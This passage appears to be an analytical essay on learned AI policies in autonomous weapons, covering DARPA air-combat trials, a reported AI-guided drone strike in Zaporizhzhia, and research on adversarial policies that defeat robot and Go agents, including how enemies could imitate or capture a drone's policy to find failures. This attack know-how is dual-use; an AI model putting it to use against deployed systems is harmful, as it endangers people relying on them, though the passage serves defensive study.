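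On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in much of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm this, and that the outage caused a surge of requests. Drones that refer doubtful targets to a person could have the same problem. An officer who can handle a question from one drone might be overwhelmed if 100 drones all met the same unfamiliar object.

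Buying drones from different makers may reduce the risk of shared errors less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Target-recognition software may behave differently from language models, but makers who train on similar images could easily produce software that makes similar mistakes.

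Launching in stages is a simpler precaution. If the commander sends five drones first and waits for the results, a flaw shared by every drone causes five wrong attacks instead of 100. This works only if someone can see what the first five did, and if the other 95 will fly in the same conditions.

### Learned agents in air combat

The best-documented military tests of learned policies come from air combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held to explore whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. In the final on 20 August 2020, an agent built by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted it. Nine months earlier, the competing agents had struggled just to fly the aircraft. Aviation Week's report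 on the final, *DARPA*, says the winning agent had learned from at least 4 billion training examples. The agent turned hard from the start of each fight and fired at its opponent from high angles.

Human pilots don't practise that way, because US training rules restrict head-on gun attacks to avoid collisions. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the simulated agents had not yet been trained to follow combat training rules, or even the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. The agent therefore violated no instruction. Its training rewarded winning, and a near-collision in a simulator has no consequences.

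Designers added limits on airframe stress before the agents flew a real aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Agents from four developers then flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 later used to test safety filters, with a safety pilot on board (DARPA, 2023). In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it, and the safety pilots never had to take over.

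The agents seem to have kept to the rules this time. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that they followed all training rules, and Breaking Defense (2024) cites a DARPA video stating that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Officials declined to say how often the AI won, so the public knows more about whether the agents stayed within their limits than about how well they fought.

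These flights are good evidence that a learned agent can fight at close range without breaking the rules, but weak evidence of how rarely it would break them. Even if all 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 had tested the same agent without a violation, its violation rate could still have been as high as 13 per cent per flight. But the flights did not all test one policy, because the pilots switched between agents and, according to the U.S. Air Force, the teams made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during that period.

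According to Search, the agents also received the opponent's position and movements as data, fewer than 100 numbers in all, whereas in combat they would have to work these out from sensors. The tests therefore left out some of the conditions in which a policy is most likely to receive unfamiliar inputs, such as a false radar warning or an infrared camera that loses its target against the sky.

Tests in April 2026 closed part of this gap. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) reports that agents used live infrared data to steer the X-62 towards airborne targets. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. Even if the same agent flew all 27 without a violation, its true violation rate could be about 10 per cent. A parallel programme tested safety rules meant to keep agents within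 limits set by the user.

According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights within visual range by September 2026, and the next step was combat at longer distances. DARPA (2026) had announced in July that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from the regular fleet, with a pilot on board who could switch the agent off. The programme's manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how far people could trust such agents in the confusion of war.

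### Do tight limits make opacity acceptable?

A defender of learned weapons can reply that commanders don't need to understand a policy if its limits are tight enough. Scharre's comparison of two radar-hunting weapons supports this. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, while the Harpy loitering munition can search a wide area for over two and a half hours. If both had the same fault in their target recognition, the Harpy would be more likely to find a wrong target to attack because it can search for longer and over a larger area.

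An hour's search by the drone over the town with 2,000 civilian vehicles and no radar carries an 86 per cent chance of a wrong attack. If the commander cut the search to four and a half minutes, the chance would fall to 14 per cent, because the drone would meet only 150 vehicles, assuming it passed them at the same rate.

But the shorter limit only reduces the number of vehicles the drone meets. It doesn't change the chance that the drone mistakes any one of them for a radar. If the local vans look unlike any in the training data, and the error rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the chance of a wrong attack within four and a half minutes is 95 per cent. The drone can hit a van while staying within its limits on area, time and number of attacks.

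The defence is therefore strongest where the area contains nothing that the drone could wrongly attack. Scharre thinks armed forces could already use autonomous weapons lawfully in some such places, for example against military vehicles or undersea targets where there are no civilians. In a town, the commander also needs to know how often the policy makes mistakes, and distribution shift makes estimates of that rate unreliable.

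### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

A Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows that restricting an autonomous weapon to a small area may do little to protect people nearby. The New York Times reported in August that a drone guided entirely by AI had killed three civilians there. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from Ukrainian officials and experts who had examined the wreckage. The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but had no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six sent no radio signals. On the computer, investigators found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of target the software could recognise.

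The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that an operator apparently programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks would choose the final target. The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The account comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage reporters photographed came from other drones in the attack. If the account is right, the drone went to the correct place, looked for the intended kind of object and missed it by a short distance.

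A smaller permitted area is unlikely to have prevented this, because the explosion happened next to the assigned target. Perfect software might not have saved anyone either, since a direct hit on a propane tank at a petrol station could also have killed people nearby. Whoever chose that target could have foreseen the danger to civilians without knowing anything about the neural network.

People make serious mistakes inside the permitted area too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, but the order to fire left two Rangers wounded. Ramos thinks that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, but that machines can't replace human judgement in close combat on the ground. The story doesn't prove this, since Ramos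 also says that software might have spotted a contradiction in the reports. But it does show that a commander should compare a drone's error rate with that of people in the same place, not with perfection, and should also compare how quickly someone can stop a mistake. Ramos learned that something was wrong from a panicked radio call, but nobody could have called off the drones over Zaporizhzhia by radio because they had no antenna.

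## Can an enemy foresee a learned policy that its owner cannot?

A commander wants to be able to predict how a system will behave without the enemy being able to do so. A learned policy can reverse this, because an enemy may find a situation in which it fails nearly every time while its owner cannot say where it will fail.

An enemy can foresee a learned policy that its owner cannot, because the owner has to know how the drone behaves in every situation it might meet, while the enemy needs only one situation that it can bring about and in which the drone reliably fails. Suppose a radar crew can present a search drone with 10,000 different scenes by combining nets, decoys, smoke and parking places, and the drone handles all but ten of them correctly. Testers who try 300 scenes at random have only about a 26 per cent chance of seeing a failure, but a crew that has found one of the ten can use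 it every day.

### Guessing the next move and knowing a weakness

An enemy can know such a scene without being able to predict the drone's next action. Suppose a certain pattern of tarpaulin makes the drone's software label a radar as a lorry. The crew under the tarpaulin doesn't know which lane order the drone has drawn, so it can't tell when the drone will pass over, but the drone will ignore the radar whenever it does.

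The chance that a policy fails in a situation s is

P(failure in s) = Σ π(a | s) F(s, a)

where the sum is over the possible actions, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and F(s, a) is the chance that this action leads to failure. If F is close to 1 for every action the policy is likely to take, changing the odds among those actions makes almost no difference. Randomising helps only if it gives enough probability to an action that avoids the failure.

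For example, the drone could carry two recognition programs and choose one at random before each flight. It would then find the radar half the time, as long as the tarpaulin fools only one of the programs.

### An opponent that wins by falling over

An adversarial policy is an opponent's behaviour trained to make a particular learned policy fail. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on simulated robots that other researchers had trained to compete at simple sports. In one game, a humanoid runner must get past a humanoid blocker to reach a finish line. The ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of matches.

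The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it. The new blocker could play any number of games against the runner but had no access to the runner's weights. It collapsed into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over untouched. The new blocker never learned to block or stand up, but it won 86 per cent of games after less than 3 per cent as much training as the runner had received. Training an attacker like this took about eight hours on four processor cores.

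The runner's policy was random, in that it drew each action from a probability distribution, and this didn't save it.

To find out why the attack worked, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, false reading of the blocker's position. The blinded runner beat the collapsing blocker 99 per cent of the time, but did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. So the attacker had beaten the runner by exploiting the same information that helped the runner in normal games.

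Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp were just as strange to the runner, but they won less than 1 per cent of games. Distribution shift makes failures possible, and an attacker can use training to find the particular strange inputs that cause them.

The attack was weaker when the rules limited what the attacker could do. In a sumo game, where falling over meant losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It did very well against one of three victims but worse than ordinary opponents against the other two. The attacker also won much less often when the robots had simpler bodies, which gave it fewer joint positions to show its victim. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of over 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that each capability engineers add to a robot gives attackers something new to attack.

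### Beating a superhuman Go program

Those robots were clumsy, so their weakness might have come from poor training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose a much stronger victim, KataGo, which was then the best publicly available program for Go. In this board game, players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, which is called self-play. It searches ahead before each move, and the more positions it examines, the better it plays.

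The first attack made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the attacker lost all its next 1,000 games.

They trained another attacker against the protected program, this time using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation. It found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This also worked on KataGo without the extra rule:

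| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The Go program KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Searching further ahead helps, but a drone that has to react within a second couldn't do nearly that much searching.

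The attacker was a terrible Go player and lost to amateurs. When it beat KataGo, KataGo's owner had almost no warning. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring.

The Go experiments also show that an enemy can know what kind of position a policy will misjudge without being able to predict its individual moves. The attacker used a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. When Wang and colleagues set it against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, its predictions were constantly wrong, and it won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games respectively. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring trick by studying the attacker's games. This player couldn't have predicted KataGo's moves one by one, but beat a top-ranked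 KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time without any help from software.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won almost no games against the new networks. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different ring.

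Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table shows how the best new attacker did against each.

| Defence | Games a new attacker won |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the ring attack | 92% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then a defender | 90% |
| Replacing the network with a different type, a vision transformer | 78% |

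The attackers needed 8 per cent of the computation used for the defence in the first row, and 26 per cent of that used for the defended program's whole training in the second. Most attackers used some version of the ring. A human beginner can learn to avoid it after a short explanation, but the programs kept failing to recognise new versions even after training on many old ones.

The defender needed relatively little computation to block any fixed attack. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. Another attacker won 81 per cent of games against the final program when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. A defender can therefore make attacks less reliable and increase the computation they require, though Tseng and colleagues never reached a point where a new attack failed.

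### Newer training methods

Those networks date from 2022 to 2024, and self-play may have been part of the problem, since training only against copies of itself does little to push a program to explore unusual tactics. Researchers have since tested methods that train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a thesis, reports that two such methods produced policies harder to exploit than one trained alone. An attacker with enough practice still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time.

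*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The researchers trained attackers against frozen copies of Solly from different stages of its training. Attackers gained less from the later copies, about 0.25 units per round in a small three-player version. So more training can reduce exploitability, and Go may be an unusually bad case. But an attacker's score reflects only the weaknesses it found, and a better attacker might find others.

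Experiments with drones suggest that an owner can't assume the latest version of a policy is the hardest to beat. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a pursuing drone to keep an evading drone in its camera's view. They saved an evader from partway through training and tested successive versions of the pursuer against it. In two runs, the pursuer kept this evader in view 73 and 71 per cent of the time after 10,000 training updates, but only 54 and 43 per cent of the time at the end of training. The pursuer had adapted to newer opponents and got worse against an old one, even though nobody had trained the evader to exploit the later pursuer. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) lists this kind of forgetting among the known problems of training drones against each other.

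Attackers may not have to train an opponent to find a policy's weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a strong policy plays badly. MADRID is faster than training an attacker and doesn't depend on how the policy works inside. An owner could use the same method to find weaknesses before the enemy does.

### Watching, imitating and capturing

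How much an enemy can learn about a policy depends on its access to it. An enemy that only watches drones fly sees their movements but not what their sensors detected, and it sees only the situations that happen to arise. It may notice that drones never attack radars under a particular kind of net, but it can't quickly test how they respond to a thousand other nets.

The enemy could instead use its recordings to train a stand-in policy that responds as the drone appears to, and practise against that. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) notes that an attacker could infer a drone's navigation policy in this way from the unencrypted position and speed reports that many aircraft broadcast. A military drone can switch those broadcasts off, but radar and cameras can still track it.

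Several experiments suggest that what defeats an imitation often defeats the original too:

- *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) describes an attacker who imitates a traffic-light controller using logs from only one approach to the junction. False queue reports designed to fool the imitation also worked on the real controller.
- *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) builds its stand-in from recordings of a robot behaving safely, without ever sending the robot's controller a test input.
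- Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked robot policies without access to their inner workings, by transferring attacks from other models. This cut success by up to 88 per cent on one task and 100 per cent on another.

In all three, the attacker altered the data that reached the policy. A radar crew usually can't do that and can only change the scene in front of the drone, as the collapsing blocker did. These results therefore probably overstate how useful an imitation would be to the crew.

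An imitation of a policy is most accurate in situations that the enemy has recorded often, but the failures the enemy wants to find are likely to occur in rare situations. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), which trains an attacker together with an imitation of its victim, acknowledges that a good imitation normally requires a lot of data on the victim's behaviour and is hard to achieve early on, when there is little data.

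An enemy that captures a drone and gets its software running avoids most of these difficulties. It can show the policy any scene and see the response, the same access that Wang and colleagues had to KataGo. The captured policy also stays up to date because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, engineers normally freeze a safety-critical system after testing it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. If every drone in the fleet carries the same frozen policy, the enemy can use one captured drone to practise against all of them.

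An enemy could realistically capture a drone and its policy, since investigators in Ukraine have already read files from a Russian drone's computer. Encrypting the software, or erasing it in a crash, would make it harder for the enemy to run. The owner could also retrain the policy after losing a drone, which may for a while block attacks developed against the old version. In the Go experiments, an attack on one version of KataGo sometimes failed against another. But once people understood the ring trick, it worked on programs by several makers, so a new policy trained in much the same way may well keep the old weakness.

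### Switching off the randomness

A captured policy is even more useful to an enemy if it contains no randomness, and developers remove the randomness from many policies before deploying them. During reinforcement learning, a policy has to vary its actions to find out which work best. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) study the common approach of adding random noise to the policy during training and switching it off afterwards. They explain that this is often necessary in real applications for reliability, safety and traceability. A policy without noise always gives the same command for the same inputs, so testers can repeat a failure and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

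An enemy with a copy of the policy can then reproduce its behavior too. If the enemy, which already knows the policy's weakness, can also work out what the drone's sensors will detect, it can calculate the drone's next turn exactly.

Switching off the randomness can also weaken a good mixed strategy. If engineers replace the one-in-three draw at the ridge with its most likely result, the drone will always fly south, and its guaranteed chance of survival will fall from 0.73 to 0.6.

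It is better to remove the training noise from the flying and recognition software and have a separate component randomly choose the lane order or route. The training noise is meant to help the policy learn, and nobody has chosen its size or odds to mislead an enemy. Testers can check the odds in the separate component, and the drone can record each choice so that investigators can still reconstruct the flight. This makes the drone's next move uncertain again, but the tarpaulin still works.

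### How much does scarce practice protect a drone?

The attackers in these games could play millions of rounds against a victim that never changed, and lost nothing when they failed. A radar crew may meet a drone a few times a month, can't always tell why the drone acted as it did, and may not survive a bad guess.

Suppose the drone fails in one of every 1,000 scenes a crew could arrange. An enemy who can run the software in a simulator could try a million scenes and expect to find about 1,000 failures. A crew that tries one new scene at each of 20 encounters has about a 2 per cent chance of finding any.

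Chance makes this harder still. If crews normally survive half of their encounters and the tarpaulin raises that to 80 per cent, a crew that uses it five times has only a 33 per cent chance of surviving all five. A crew with no working trick has a 3 per cent chance. If ten crews each try a different useless trick five times, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one survives all five encounters and recommends its trick to the others.

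KataGo's history supports this argument. After its release in 2019, many enthusiasts and professionals played against it or used it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they trained software to look for them.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) shows how little even software may learn from limited practice. Its agents had 800 hands of a card game to study each of 24 flawed opponents. The best methods made a clear profit against 13 of the 24. Their average gain was less than a fifth of what an agent with perfect knowledge of the opponents could have made. Trying to exploit an opponent fully was also dangerous, because the strategy that does this is itself easy to exploit. Similarly, a radar crew that relies entirely on its tarpaulin will be vulnerable if the owner changes the software.

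However, an enemy can do much of its practising before the first encounter. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) trains one attacker against a wide range of simulated opponents, from naive to advanced, so that it can adapt to an unknown one during play. Simulators of real drones are also improving. Tang and colleagues adjusted theirs using about 50 manually piloted flights per aircraft, then put the trained policies on real drones without further training. All ten test flights, held in an empty indoor arena, finished without a crash. However, the simulator modelled the drones' flight but not the performance of recognition software on a cluttered battlefield. Calibrating it also required the aircraft and a record of their commands, which an enemy would have only after capturing one.

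The enemy also needs to find a weakness only once. Training the attacker that found the ring trick took the equivalent of over 2,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor, but Go players then learned the trick from game records and used it against programs that the attacker had never played. Similarly, a laboratory could use one captured drone to find out which tarpaulin works against it, then send a photograph of that tarpaulin to every radar crew.

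Go differs from war in ways that could make a drone either harder or easier to fool than KataGo. A Go player can place each stone exactly, but a tarpaulin meant to fool a drone can sag, and the drone sees it from different heights and in different light, so a trick that works in the laboratory may fail outdoors. However, a Go player is limited to legal moves on a small board, while an enemy with smoke, paint, jammers and decoys has far more to try. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because the limits on play should have made it one of the easiest settings for building a robust system.

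Enemy crews get little practice against a new drone, and this probably protects it quite well from those working by trial and error. It offers little protection once the enemy can run the software, and the owner may not know when that happens. It is therefore sensible for the owner to attack the policy first, since the owner has the best access to it and can train adversaries against it for months before the first flight. This will remove some weaknesses, but the Go results give no reason to expect it to remove them all.

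Tseng and colleagues also suggest defences that update the system during use, while the attacker is still learning. If a drone's policy were updated this way, the enemy would no longer be studying a fixed policy, but the owner's test results would go out of date. An owner who wants to keep the policy fixed could instead watch for a sudden run of failures. If the drone normally finds nine radars in ten, the chance of missing three in a row is one in 1,000, so three straight misses would be a strong sign that the enemy has found a weakness. But a drone that mistakes a radar for a lorry reports an empty box, and the commander may not learn of the miss until the radar guides a missile at the next aircraft.
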